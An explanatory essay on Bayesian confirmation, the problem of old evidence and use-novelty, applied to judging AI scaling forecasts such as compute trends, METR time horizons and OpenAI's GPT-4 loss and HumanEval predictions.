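# Old evidence and use-novelty: judging what confirms an AI scaling forecast

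## What it means for data to confirm a forecast

An AI scaling forecast predicts how some measured feature of AI systems will change as developers put more resources into them, or as the years pass. The forecaster usually gathers past measurements, fits a curve to them and reads later values off the curve. Philosophers call the support that evidence gives a hypothesis "confirmation". Scaling forecasts make an old question about confirmation pressing, because at publication the forecaster already knows nearly all the data that agree with the curve, and chose the curve because it agreed with them.

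Only data can confirm a forecast, and for a forecast about AI, that means measurements of models, chips and training runs. Publishing a forecast adds no such measurements, though the publication date helps a reader work out which ones the forecaster could have seen, so it is some evidence about the forecaster. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave timing no weight of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts his 1921 argument that a mere guess gains nothing from "the lucky fact of its preceding" the cases that support it. Keynes granted that hypotheses proposed in advance are often better supported, but he attributed this to the other grounds their authors usually had for proposing them.

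### Probability before and after the data

The leading account of confirmation in the philosophy of science is Bayesian. It starts from the fact that people believe some things more strongly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will live until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Bayesians call these degrees of belief credences and hold that they should obey the rules of probability.

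Three probabilities matter when new evidence E bears on a hypothesis H. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. People often confuse the likelihood with the posterior, but a hypothesis can make the evidence very probable and still be improbable.

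Bayes's theorem connects the three. Norton (2009), in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, writes it in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a judge thinks the largest training runs are equally likely to be still growing at their recent rate or to have slowed to half that rate, and ignores other possibilities for simplicity. A company then announces a very large run. The judge estimates that the probability of such an announcement was 0.6 if growth had continued and 0.15 if it had slowed. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.15 = 4, so even odds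 become 4 to 1, and the probability of continued growth rises from 0.5 to 4/5, or 0.8.

If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence was about as likely either way and the probability hardly moves. A forecast can therefore agree perfectly with the data and gain little or no support, because the same data were to be expected without it. Norton cautions that the probability calculus does not establish that the ratio is large; the judge has to assume it. In the example, the result depends on the 0.15, which came from the judge's opinion of what a slowdown would look like.

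It is also hard to say how probable the data are if a forecast is false, since "false" covers slowdowns, accelerations, sudden jumps and much else. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, avoid this difficulty by giving a version of the theorem that compares the hypothesis with one named rival. The likelihood ratio then measures how far the evidence shifts the odds between those two. But the evidence can strongly favor a forecast over its rival even when both are wrong.

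Evidence can raise a forecast's probability and still leave the forecast unlikely. If a forecast starts at odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 0.01, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 99, a probability of about 0.04. In Hájek and Joyce's medical example, a positive test is evidence that the patient has the disease, but a false positive may still be the more likely explanation. They call the rise in probability "incremental confirmation" and use "absolute confirmation" for total support that passes some threshold. Evidence can also count against a forecast that remains probably true. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of one quarter lowers a forecast's probability from 0.95 to about 0.83.

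The rise in probability is the more useful sense for judging a forecast, because it separates what the data contributed from what the judge believed beforehand. In this sense, the same data can confirm competing forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation describes a patient with an infection of unknown origin whom antibiotics fail to cure. The failure is evidence against a bacterial infection, so it lends some support to each of several viral diagnoses, although at most one of them may be right. Similarly, a record-breaking model can confirm both a forecast of steady growth and a forecast of accelerating growth, if it is mainly evidence against the idea that progress has stopped.

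### The parts of a forecast

A forecast has three parts, and "the data confirm the forecast" is vague until we specify which part is meant. The core claim is the general part, without specific numbers, such as the claim that growth is exponential. The fitted parameters are the numbers that the core claim leaves open. The forecaster gets them from the data, usually by choosing the values that bring the curve closest to the measured points. The projection is what the completed curve gives for dates or sizes that nobody has yet measured.

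For exponential growth the three parts fit into one line:

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

The core claim is the shape of the equation. The fitted parameters are the starting value y₀ and the doubling time d. A quantity that goes from 10 to 80 in eighteen months has doubled three times, so d is six months. The projection comes from putting a later date into t, and it is sensitive to d. Starting from 100 units, a doubling time of six months gives eight doublings in four years and a value of 25,600, while a doubling time of eight months gives six doublings and 6,400. Two forecasters who agree on the core claim but differ by two months on the doubling time can therefore make four-year projections that differ by a factor of four.

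Data can confirm a forecast as a whole without confirming every part of it. Hájek and Joyce point out that, for incremental confirmation, evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for whatever follows from it only in special cases. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.5 to "growth has been exponential so far" and 0.4 to "growth will be exponential for the next four years", and treats the two as independent. The probability that both are true is then 0.2. If past measurements raise the probability of the first claim to 0.8, the probability of both rises to 0.32. The data have confirmed the forecast as a whole, but the probability of the claim about the next four years is still 0.4. Full independence is an extreme assumption, and most people think that a trend's past tells them something about its future. How much it tells them depends on whether the causes of the growth will persist,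 which no one can tell from a graph of past values alone.

### Three kinds of AI scaling forecast

Some forecasts relate a model's loss to its training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Loss measures the model's prediction errors, for instance in guessing the next word of a text, so lower is better. A typical core claim is a power law with a floor, L = L₀ + a/C^b, where C is training compute and L₀, a and b are fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute then divides the part of the loss above the floor by the same factor, which is about 1.26 if b is 0.1. The equation contains no date, so a laboratory that doubts the curve can test it by training another model at a size of its choosing and measuring the loss, provided that it can pay for the run.

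Other forecasts relate training compute to the date. Their core claim is usually that compute grows exponentially, and the parameter of most interest is the doubling time. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. The curve describes what companies have chosen to buy and build, so it depends on budgets, chip supply and electricity as well as engineering. Each year happens only once, so forecasters can't repeat it to get a second sample.

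The forecasts that attract most attention plot capability against date or compute, so they need a number for capability, such as a test score. One such number is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, explains how to calculate it. METR hires skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which are chiefly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average (geometric mean) of their successful completion times as the length of each task. It runs an AI model on over a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

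The hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human expert needs for a task. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the figure does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third, so the horizon does not imply an even chance of success on each task. Each point on a graph of horizons is itself the result of a fit, and a trend line through the points is a second fit, so an error in the task lengths or in the choice of tasks carries over into the trend.

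A forecast's core claim can also depend on the data as much as a parameter does, as the horizon data show. METR preferred an exponential trend after comparing it with linear and hyperbolic ones on models released between early 2019 and March 2025. It set aside a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. It also noted that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. Data from that early part have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two shapes, even though their projections end up far apart.

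Forecasters often combine these curves, using the date to predict compute and the compute to predict capability. A new measurement may then test only one of these predictions. If a company completes an enormous training run when the compute trend predicted, that supports the trend but doesn't show how much the extra compute improved capability.

### Two puzzles about known data

A forecaster may cite ten years of measurements, E, as support for a hypothesis H because its curve fits them closely. On the simplest reading of Bayes's theorem, measurements that are already known cannot give any support. A judge who already knows E gives it a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and P(H | E) equals P(H). Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Clark Glymour pressed it against the Bayesians in 1980. Yet scientists often cite known facts in favour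 of new theories, and it would be odd if they were always mistaken, so Bayesians need to explain how known data can raise a hypothesis's probability.

The other puzzle concerns how the forecaster arrived at the curve. Accommodation means building or adjusting a hypothesis to fit given evidence. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more when the hypothesis predicted it than when somebody accommodated it. Two forecasters might publish the same equation with the same numbers, where one derived it from a theory of how chips and budgets grow, without looking at the record of past training runs, and the other adjusted the numbers until the curve matched that record. The match seems more impressive in the first case, because the second forecaster chose the numbers to produce it. But the equation and the data are the same in both cases, and it is not obvious why the way someone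 arrived at the equation should affect whether it is true. Knowing a datum is also different from using it, since a forecaster may know last year's figures and leave them out of the fit.

The Victorian philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed over whether a successful prediction counts for more than a fit to known facts. In *Novum organon renovatum* (1858), Whewell held that hypotheses "ought to foretel phenomena which have not yet been observed", and that chance could not explain the agreement when such phenomena turned out as calculated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, he thought it would be miraculous for Newton's theory to yield the existence, location and mass of Neptune, as it did in 1846, if the theory were false. Mill had rejected this view in 1843. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote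 that fulfilled predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them much weight. He argued that a hypothesis that already matched the known facts in many respects might well match them in one more without being true. Whewell compared the successful theorist to someone who copies a long inscription and correctly guesses the last half-dozen letters while they are covered, which he thought showed that the person must have understood the text. Mill answered that a mistaken reading that fitted all the visible letters could be expected to fit the few hidden ones too. However, Whewell thought most highly of a hypothesis that explains a class of facts "not contemplated in its construction". One of his main examples was that Newton's theory of gravitation explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the Earth's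 axis that astronomers had known about since antiquity. Some of the best evidence in Whewell's book was therefore old, and it counted strongly because nobody had built the theory to fit it.

### The order of judgement

Anyone judging a scaling forecast does best to start by recording what the forecaster knew and how they used each datum, because every later judgement depends on this record and memories fade. The judge can then measure how far the known data favour the forecast over a stated rival. The data used in fitting need separate treatment, since they may strongly support a growth rate but hardly support the core claim at all. The next step is to test the forecast on data that played no part in the fit, whether older figures the forecaster left out or later measurements. The last step is to consider the forecaster's track record and count the forecasts they made, because somebody who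 publishes twenty different curves can expect one of them to come close.

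## Recording what the forecaster knew and what each datum was used for

A judge needs to establish whether the forecaster knew each measurement behind a forecast and how they used it. The two are easy to confuse. Philosophers of science separated them mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, while arguing about what makes a fact "novel" for a theory. An experiment in optics shows how their answers differ.

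In 1818 the Academy of Sciences in Paris considered a memoir by Augustin Fresnel on diffraction, the spreading of light around the edges of objects. Fresnel held that light is a wave in an elastic medium, while his opponents held that it is a stream of particles. Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and Duhemian realism*, recounts what followed. Siméon Poisson, a supporter of the particle theory who sat on the jury, worked out that if Fresnel was right, a small round disc should have a bright spot at the centre of its shadow. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel's theory also accounted for the pattern that light makes as it passes a straight edge, which physicists had long known about.

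### From new facts to unused facts

Karl Popper and, after him, Imre Lakatos tied novelty to time. A fact is temporally novel for a theory if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Popper wrote in 1963 that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions, ones we would have expected to fail if we had not had the theory. By this standard, the white spot supports Fresnel's theory and the straight-edge pattern does not.

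But this standard excludes some of the best evidence in science. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right rate, and physicists treat this as strong support for it. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, adds that known facts can still test a new theory, because the theory might have implied something false about them. Few new theories get every known fact right. A forecast of training compute derived from chip prices and company budgets could easily contradict the record of past training runs, so it passes a real test if it agrees with that record, however old the record is.

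Elie Zahar tried to repair the definition in 1973 by counting a fact as novel if explaining it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. Philosophers now call this problem-novelty, and it allows the theorist to have already known the fact. But Zahar's example was that Einstein had not used the known behaviour of Mercury to build his theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Michael Gardner pointed out in 1982 that this is a different idea, which he called use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it.

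Any theory of diffraction had to deal with the straight-edge pattern, so the pattern belonged to Fresnel's problem and was not problem-novel. It was still use-novel if he did not adjust the theory to match it. Likewise, past training runs are part of the problem for anyone who forecasts training compute, but a forecaster who works from chip prices and budgets can build the forecast without them.

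*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) describes a practical drawback of use-novelty. Anyone can compare the dates of a theory and an experiment, but it is much harder to find out whether a theorist used a result they knew. Gardner saw that the theorist may not know either, since people can tailor a theory to a familiar fact without noticing. He suggested counting a fact as novel only if the theorist had not known it.

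A forecaster could also deliberately hide what she knew. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who gathers evidence in secret, adjusts her theory to fit it and then publicly "predicts" the same evidence. To outsiders, she looks just like a scientist who made an honest prediction. Douglas and Magnus think such deception is rare, but a forecaster with access to unpublished test scores would have the opportunity. For doubtful cases, they sensibly suggest presuming that the theorist accommodated the evidence and then asking how much support it gives the theory on that assumption.

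### Novelty relative to a rival

Alan Musgrave had objected to Zahar's approach in 1974. It implied that a fact could support a theory as proposed by one scientist, but not the same theory as proposed by another who had used the fact to reach it. Musgrave thought this absurd. He preferred to compare a theory with its most plausible current rival, and to count a fact in the theory's favour only if the rival does not also imply it. The white spot qualifies because, as far as Leconte knows, nobody derived it from the particle theory. So does Mercury's orbit, which the standard Newtonian account got wrong. This comparison doesn't require knowing how anyone arrived at the theory.

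Worrall replies that this standard also discards good evidence. Newton's theory and Einstein's both explain the precession of the equinoxes naturally, yet on Musgrave's account the precession gives Einstein's theory no support. Worse, the account implies that the precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped doing so once Einstein's theory appeared, although neither Newton's theory nor the observations had changed. Worrall concludes that the precession supports both theories and favours neither.

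Musgrave's question still helps someone choose between two forecasts, and the likelihood ratio is one way to answer it, but it belongs to a later step. When compiling the record, a judge should keep data that a rival forecast fits equally well, because the rival may change without altering the history of the data. Mayo (2014) distinguishes temporal novelty, novelty relative to available hypotheses and use-novelty. She finds that use-novelty best captures the common objection to using evidence twice, once to build a hypothesis and again to support it, but she does not accept that such double use is always a mistake.

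### Whether anyone needed the datum

Jarrett Leplin made a more general version of Musgrave's complaint about persons in 1997, when he wrote that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" do not seem to bear on how well supported the theory is. The opening section raised the same doubt about two forecasters who publish the same equation after reaching it in different ways.

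Worrall largely agrees, and his mature view takes account of the objection. He holds that use matters only as a sign of a logical relation between the theory and the evidence, which is whether constructing the theory required the datum. Fresnel's general idea that light is a wave does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so somebody has to measure it, for example from the spacing of the bright and dark bands that the light produces. Poisson, by contrast, derived the white spot from the theory with only natural assumptions, before anyone had looked for it.

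Supporters of the particle theory could have explained the spot afterwards by supposing that the disc exerts a force on passing particles. But Worrall points out that nothing in the idea of light particles suggests a force that would steer them to the centre of the shadow. Supporters would have had to work out the force from the observed spot. Fresnel's theory predicted the spot without using it as an input, so the spot favours his theory even after his opponents have their own explanation.

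This test also gives a plausible result for a proof that Fresnel published after Arago's experiment, when he knew about the bright spot. Fresnel divided the light passing around the disc into rings of equal area. Light from neighbouring rings cancels, except for half the vibration from the innermost ring, which leaves the centre of the shadow lit as though the disc were not there. Leconte argues that the bright spot was still use-novel for this proof because Fresnel had designed the rings mainly for another case, the dark spot that can appear behind a round hole, so his method did not depend on knowing about the bright one.

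It also answers Musgrave's objection, because two scientists who reach the same theory by different routes get the same verdict. The verdict depends only on whether some route to the theory can do without the datum. Leplin's definition of novelty comes close to this. In *A Novel Defense of Scientific Realism*, he requires that a novel result play no essential role in the theory's origin, even indirectly, and that no competing theory provide a basis for predicting it. The first condition resembles Worrall's test, and the second resembles Musgrave's.

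Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, credits Worrall with trying to remove accidents of history from judgements of confirmation but finds faults in the result. Samuel Schindler's criticism matters more for forecasts. As Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz (2014) summarise it in *Introduction*, Schindler finds two separate accounts in Worrall's work, one about whether the theorist used the data and another about whether the data fixed the theory's free parameters. A forecaster can use data without fixing any number in the equation, for instance by looking at a graph to choose the kind of curve. Worrall uses "parameter" broadly enough to cover almost any choice a theory leaves open, but a judge who looks only for fitted numbers will miss choices like the kind of curve.

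When a forecast comes from a curve fitted to past measurements, the judge should start by recording which data the forecaster used, because this can often be found out, while it is seldom clear at once which data the forecaster needed. If someone later derives the same growth rate from independent figures, the judge can revise the record, because the forecast no longer depends on the data that originally supplied the rate.

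### Sorting the data into four groups

The record can be a table with one entry for each datum, or for each batch of data that the forecaster treated alike.

| Group | What the data did | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | Set the parameters, such as the doubling time | The list of points in the fit |
| Shaping data | Suggested the curve, the measure or the start date | Earlier drafts, rejected alternatives, reasons for leaving points out |
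| Known but unused data | Played no part, though the forecaster could have seen them | Publication dates, and a derivation that works without them |
| Data not yet available | Played no part, because nobody had them | The dates of the forecast and of the measurement |

Data not yet available are temporally novel, while known but unused data are only use-novel. The same datum can belong in two groups. For example, METR's early time-horizon measurements are fitting data because they supplied the growth rate of its trend, and shaping data because they also led METR to prefer an exponential curve.

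Shaping data are the easiest to overlook, because they can influence a forecast without appearing in the fit. A forecaster might have yearly figures from 2014 to 2022 for a quantity that doubled once a year until 2018 and three times a year afterwards. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all nine figures gives a doubling time of six months. The forecaster notices the bend and starts the fit at 2018 instead, which shortens the doubling time to four months and raises the projected growth over the next two years from 16-fold to 64-fold. The four figures from 2014 to 2017 helped to produce that increase, since the forecaster chose 2018 by comparing them with the later figures. But they are missing from the final fit, so a reader who checks only the list of fitted points will take them for unused data.

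The choice of measure can hide even more of the data that shaped a forecast. A forecaster may plot scores from five tests and publish only the one that makes the straightest line. The other four also shaped the forecast but don't appear in it. Similarly, someone who takes a power law from an earlier paper may never have looked at the data used to choose it, but those data shaped the forecast too.

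One way to find shaping data is to ask whether the forecaster would have made the same choice if a figure had been different. If the 2014 to 2017 figures had lain on the later line, there would have been no bend and no reason to begin at 2018. A forecaster who chose the start date for another reason, such as the introduction of a new kind of chip, might have chosen it anyway. When the answer is unclear, the judge should follow Douglas and Magnus's rule and assume that the data influenced the choice.

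### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI made two predictions about its language model GPT-4 that are unusually easy to sort in this way, because it described how it made them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) explains that a training run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted to predict from small runs how the large one would turn out.

One prediction was of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses, the kind of curve described in the opening section. It said the curve predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy" and showed the result on a graph, but did not state how large the error was.

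The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short functions in the programming language Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the pass rates of its models roughly followed another power law:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

The left side is the average logarithm of the pass rate over a set of problems P, with the sign reversed to make it positive. It shrinks towards zero as the model improves. For a single problem, halving this value raises the pass rate from 50% to about 71%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4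 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

| Group | Final loss | HumanEval pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | Losses of the smaller models | Pass rates of the smaller models |
| Shaping data | Earlier research on loss and compute, and experience that loss is less noisy than other measures | The smaller models' results, which OpenAI used to group the problems by difficulty |
| Known but unused data | Any early results from GPT-4's own run | Anything OpenAI had learned about GPT-4 since training began |
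| Data not yet available | GPT-4's final loss | The pass rates of the finished GPT-4 |

The smaller models' HumanEval results appear twice in the table because OpenAI also used them to choose which problems to analyze. OpenAI explained that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so it kept only the problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. That was reasonable, but it means the prediction succeeded only on problems where progress was already visible. It left out the problems that small models cannot solve at all, which are the ones on which a larger model might suddenly acquire a new ability.

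OpenAI stated the compute ratios loosely, writing that the models behind the loss prediction used "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4" and that those behind the HumanEval prediction used at most 1,000 times less. Taken literally, "at most" limits how little compute the models used and allows some to have used nearly as much as GPT-4. The abstract rules out this reading, since it describes predictions from models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Most likely, the largest run in the loss fit used about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the largest in the HumanEval fit about one thousandth. If so, the forecasts extrapolated over about thirteen and ten doublings of compute, respectively.

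OpenAI predicted the loss shortly after the training run started and stated that it used no partial results. It registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information from before the start. The final loss and pass rates did not yet exist on either date, so both outcomes were temporally novel. However, OpenAI may already have had some early results from the run, and its statement that it ignored them is a claim about use, which the dates alone cannot confirm.

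Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI did not state where it had registered the predictions, and readers learned of the predictions and the outcomes at the same time. OpenAI measured loss on private code. It also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, and drew its graphs with GPT-4's compute set to 1. HumanEval is public, and OpenAI reported an overall pass rate of 67.0%, but outsiders could not refit the curves without the smaller models' results and compute. They therefore could not rule out the concealed accommodation that Douglas and Magnus describe. There is no sign that it happened, and OpenAI had a good reason to avoid it, because it wanted to use the predictions to check whether the expensive run had gone to plan, and predictions adjusted afterward would have been useless for that.

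Even if we accept OpenAI's account, the success does not show that every ability can be forecast from runs with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI gave a counterexample called Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had become less accurate as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have wrongly predicted lower accuracy. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted pass-rate curves to models trained with less compute and compared the forecasts with the results of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were reliable only when the largest model in the fit was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. That study used other models and another benchmark, so it does not refute OpenAI's result at a factor of 1,000, but it suggests that reliable forecasts across so large a gap are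 unusual.

In the same report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. This 2023 plan does not show whether OpenAI or any other laboratory has published such predictions since. A later prediction would improve on the GPT-4 predictions if the laboratory released a dated copy before training, named a public test and disclosed the smaller models' results, so that outsiders could place each datum in the table themselves.

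## Measuring the support that already known data give

Once a judge has a record of what the forecaster knew, she still has to work out how strongly the known data support the forecast. The problem of old evidence makes this difficult. By Bayes's theorem, data that she already knows seem unable to raise her belief in anything, and Bayesians still disagree about how to solve this problem.

### Glymour's argument

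Let T be a theory and E some evidence that scientists knew before anyone proposed T. The argument takes four lines:

1. Scientists are certain of E, so p(E) = 1.
2. "T is true and E is false" therefore has probability 0. All of T's probability falls on cases where E is true, so p(E | T) = 1.
3. By Bayes's theorem, p(T | E) = p(T) × p(E | T) / p(E).
4. Putting in the two values, p(T | E) = p(T) × 1/1 = p(T).

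The probability of T is the same with E as without it, so E does not confirm T. This holds for any T, however well it fits E.

Replying that nobody is ever quite certain of a measurement does little to solve the problem. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, remarks that this reply would remove the problem altogether if it worked, and that even Richard Jeffrey, a leading Bayesian, did not rely on it. If T entails E, T has a probability of 0.2, and scientists are 99% sure of E, then becoming certain of E raises the probability of T only to 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202. The size of that rise depends on how much doubt about the measurement happened to remain, which has little to do with how well E supports T.

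The conclusion is hard to accept because old evidence can be very strong, as it was with Mercury's orbit. The planet's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, moves about 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, more than Newton's theory explains. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In 1915 Einstein derived a figure of 43 from general relativity. According to Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, nearly all physicists regard the perihelion as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight by the Sun, another of those tests, only afterwards. If Glymour's argument is right, the starlight could confirm general relativity but the perihelion could not, simply because of when astronomers made the two measurements.

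### Two questions in one

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber pointed out that Glymour's argument raises two problems. Eells divided them further in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), and Sprenger calls the two main questions static and dynamic in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015). The static question is whether E is evidence for T. A physicist who has known general relativity for thirty years gains no confidence from thinking about Mercury again, yet Mercury is still a good reason for her to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. The dynamic question is what raises a scientist's belief in T when she finds that T explains E. Einstein became more confident in his theory in 1915, although he had learned nothing new about Mercury.

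Eells also separates theories designed to explain E from theories that turned out to explain it. He thinks E does not confirm a theory designed to explain it, so such a theory needs support from other virtues, such as simplicity or independent evidence. Mercury's perihelion is a problem because general relativity turned out to explain it without being designed to.

His own answer to the static question is historical. E is evidence for T, for a given person, if learning E raised that person's belief in T at some time in the past. The verdict therefore depends on the order in which people learn things, as Eells shows with a set of made-up probabilities. To apply them to AI, suppose a judge gives 0.5 to the claim that training compute will keep growing at its recent rate. News of a record training run alone would raise this to 0.7, and news of an enormous chip order alone would raise it to 0.9.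 Both together would leave it at 0.8, perhaps because the run shows what the chips were for. If the judge hears about the run first, it raises her belief from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is evidence for continued growth. If she hears about the order first, the run lowers her belief from 0.9 to 0.8, so it is evidence against continued growth.

This only partly troubles Eells, but he describes a remedy that Brian Skyrms suggested to him. The judge starts from an initial set of probabilities and compares the probability of T given all the evidence with its probability given all the evidence except E. Here those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, so the run counts against continued growth whichever news came first. The remedy suits forecasts better, because two people who read the same reports in a different order should agree about what the reports support.

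### Setting the known data aside

Colin Howson offered a more general answer to the static question in 1984. As Sprenger explains it, the judge removes E from her background knowledge and asks how much learning it would change her odds on T. The probabilities she uses are counterfactual credences, the degrees of belief she would have if she did not know E. In Howson's example, someone who has watched a series of coin tosses can still say how probable those tosses would be if the coin were fair and if it were biased, and both probabilities are well below 1.

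The same method works for a series of training compute figures that everybody in the field has seen. Suppose the series lists the largest training run of each year for ten years, and every point lies within a factor of two of a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Call this fact E. One hypothesis is that compute has grown at a steady exponential rate. A rival is that it grows in bursts when companies raise new money, with pauses in between. The judge sets aside knowledge of the series and estimates the probability of E at 0.4 under steady growth and 0.1 under bursts, since bursts would only occasionally line up so well. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 in favor of steady growth.

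If she would have given steady growth a probability of one third without the series, and bursts two thirds, her odds on steady growth would have been 1 to 2. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 2 to 1, so the series raises her probability of steady growth from one third to two thirds.

The calculation also guards against counting the series twice. The judge has known about the series for years, so her belief today is probably near two thirds. If she starts from two thirds and multiplies the odds by 4 again, she gets odds of 8 to 1 and a probability of 0.89, which the evidence does not justify. Forecasters can easily make this mistake by starting from the widely shared opinion that compute grows steadily and then citing the historical series in its favour, when people hold that opinion because of the series.

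### Which credence, and would the theory exist?

Glymour had already objected to this kind of answer. There may be no fact about what someone would have believed if they had not known E. Scientists often invent a theory because of the evidence it explains, so without E the theory might never have existed. Eells adds that knowing E may once have saved a person's life, in which case she would have no beliefs at all without that knowledge.

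Van Fraassen argues that nineteenth-century science would have had to be quite different for astronomers not to have noticed the movement of Mercury's perihelion, and that nobody can say how the scientists of that other history would have received Einstein's theory. A compute forecast raises the same difficulty. If nobody had kept records of training runs, there would probably be no hypothesis of steady exponential growth to assess, and perhaps no community of forecasters to assess it.

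Charles Chihara raised a more technical objection in 1987. A person's knowledge is supposed to include whatever follows from it, so deleting E alone is not enough, because the rest of what she knows may still imply E. For example, a judge might forget the compute series but remember how many chips the largest companies bought, what they spent on electricity and how long their training runs lasted. From these she could reconstruct most of the series whichever hypothesis was true. She might then give E a probability of 0.95 under steady growth and 0.90 under bursts. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.06, and the probability of steady growth rises only from 0.333 to 0.345. If she also sets aside the chip purchases and electricity bills, the ratio returns to 4. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures what the series adds to the company accounts, and the second measures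 what the series and the accounts support together. A judge should therefore list what she has set aside along with E, because the ratio alone does not show this.

### Christensen's measure

David Christensen suggested in 1999 that the trouble lies in how Bayesians measure support. The usual measure compares the probability of T given E with the present probability of T. He compared it instead with the probability of T if E is false:

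s*(T, E) = p(T | E) − p(T | not-E)

Suppose the judge is 99% sure that the published compute series is accurate. On the earlier figures, the probability of steady growth is 0.667 if the series is accurate and 0.25 if it is not, so her present belief in steady growth is the weighted average, 0.6625. Becoming certain of the series would raise that belief by only 0.004. Christensen's measure is the difference between the two conditional probabilities, 0.667 − 0.25, or about 0.42, so it can show strong support even when she is already almost certain of the data.

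The method fails when p(E) = 1. The probability of T given not-E is the probability that T is true and E false, divided by the probability that E is false, and here both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Sprenger notes that one could supply a counterfactual credence instead, but this would improve little on Howson's proposal.

Eells and Branden Fitelson also questioned in 2000 whether s* is a good measure of support. It can rank evidence oddly. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.5. One piece of evidence, with a probability of 0.1, would raise it to 0.9. Another, with a probability of 0.8 and certain to appear if the hypothesis is true, would raise it only to 0.625. Christensen's measure gives about 0.44 to the first and 0.625 to the second, because the hypothesis would be impossible if the second did not appear. Most people would say the first supports the hypothesis more.

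### Supposing instead of remembering

Sprenger thinks the static problem needs a clearer idea of what scientists mean by evidence more than it needs a better formula. When a referee asks how probable some data would be if a theory were true, she supposes that the theory is true and works out what it would lead her to expect. She doesn't try to imagine her own past without the data. If the theory is a statistical model, the model gives the probability. On this reading, p(E | T) describes the bearing of T on E, and it can be low even when everybody knows that E happened. Sprenger sketches the idea and leaves the full account for later work.

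On this reading, the objections about alternative histories fail. The judge can suppose steady growth now, so it does not matter whether anyone would have thought of it without the compute series. Chihara's objection still applies, because the judge has to decide what else to hold fixed.

Howson changed his mind about counterfactual credences, and his 2017 paper reaches much the same calculation by a different argument. He argues that someone whose probabilities express her personal beliefs must give probability 1 to whatever she is certain of, so if she already knows E, she contradicts herself by giving it less. He therefore recommends what he calls Objective Bayesianism, in which a probability is a relation between statements. The probability of A given B depends only on what B states, not on anything else the judge knows.

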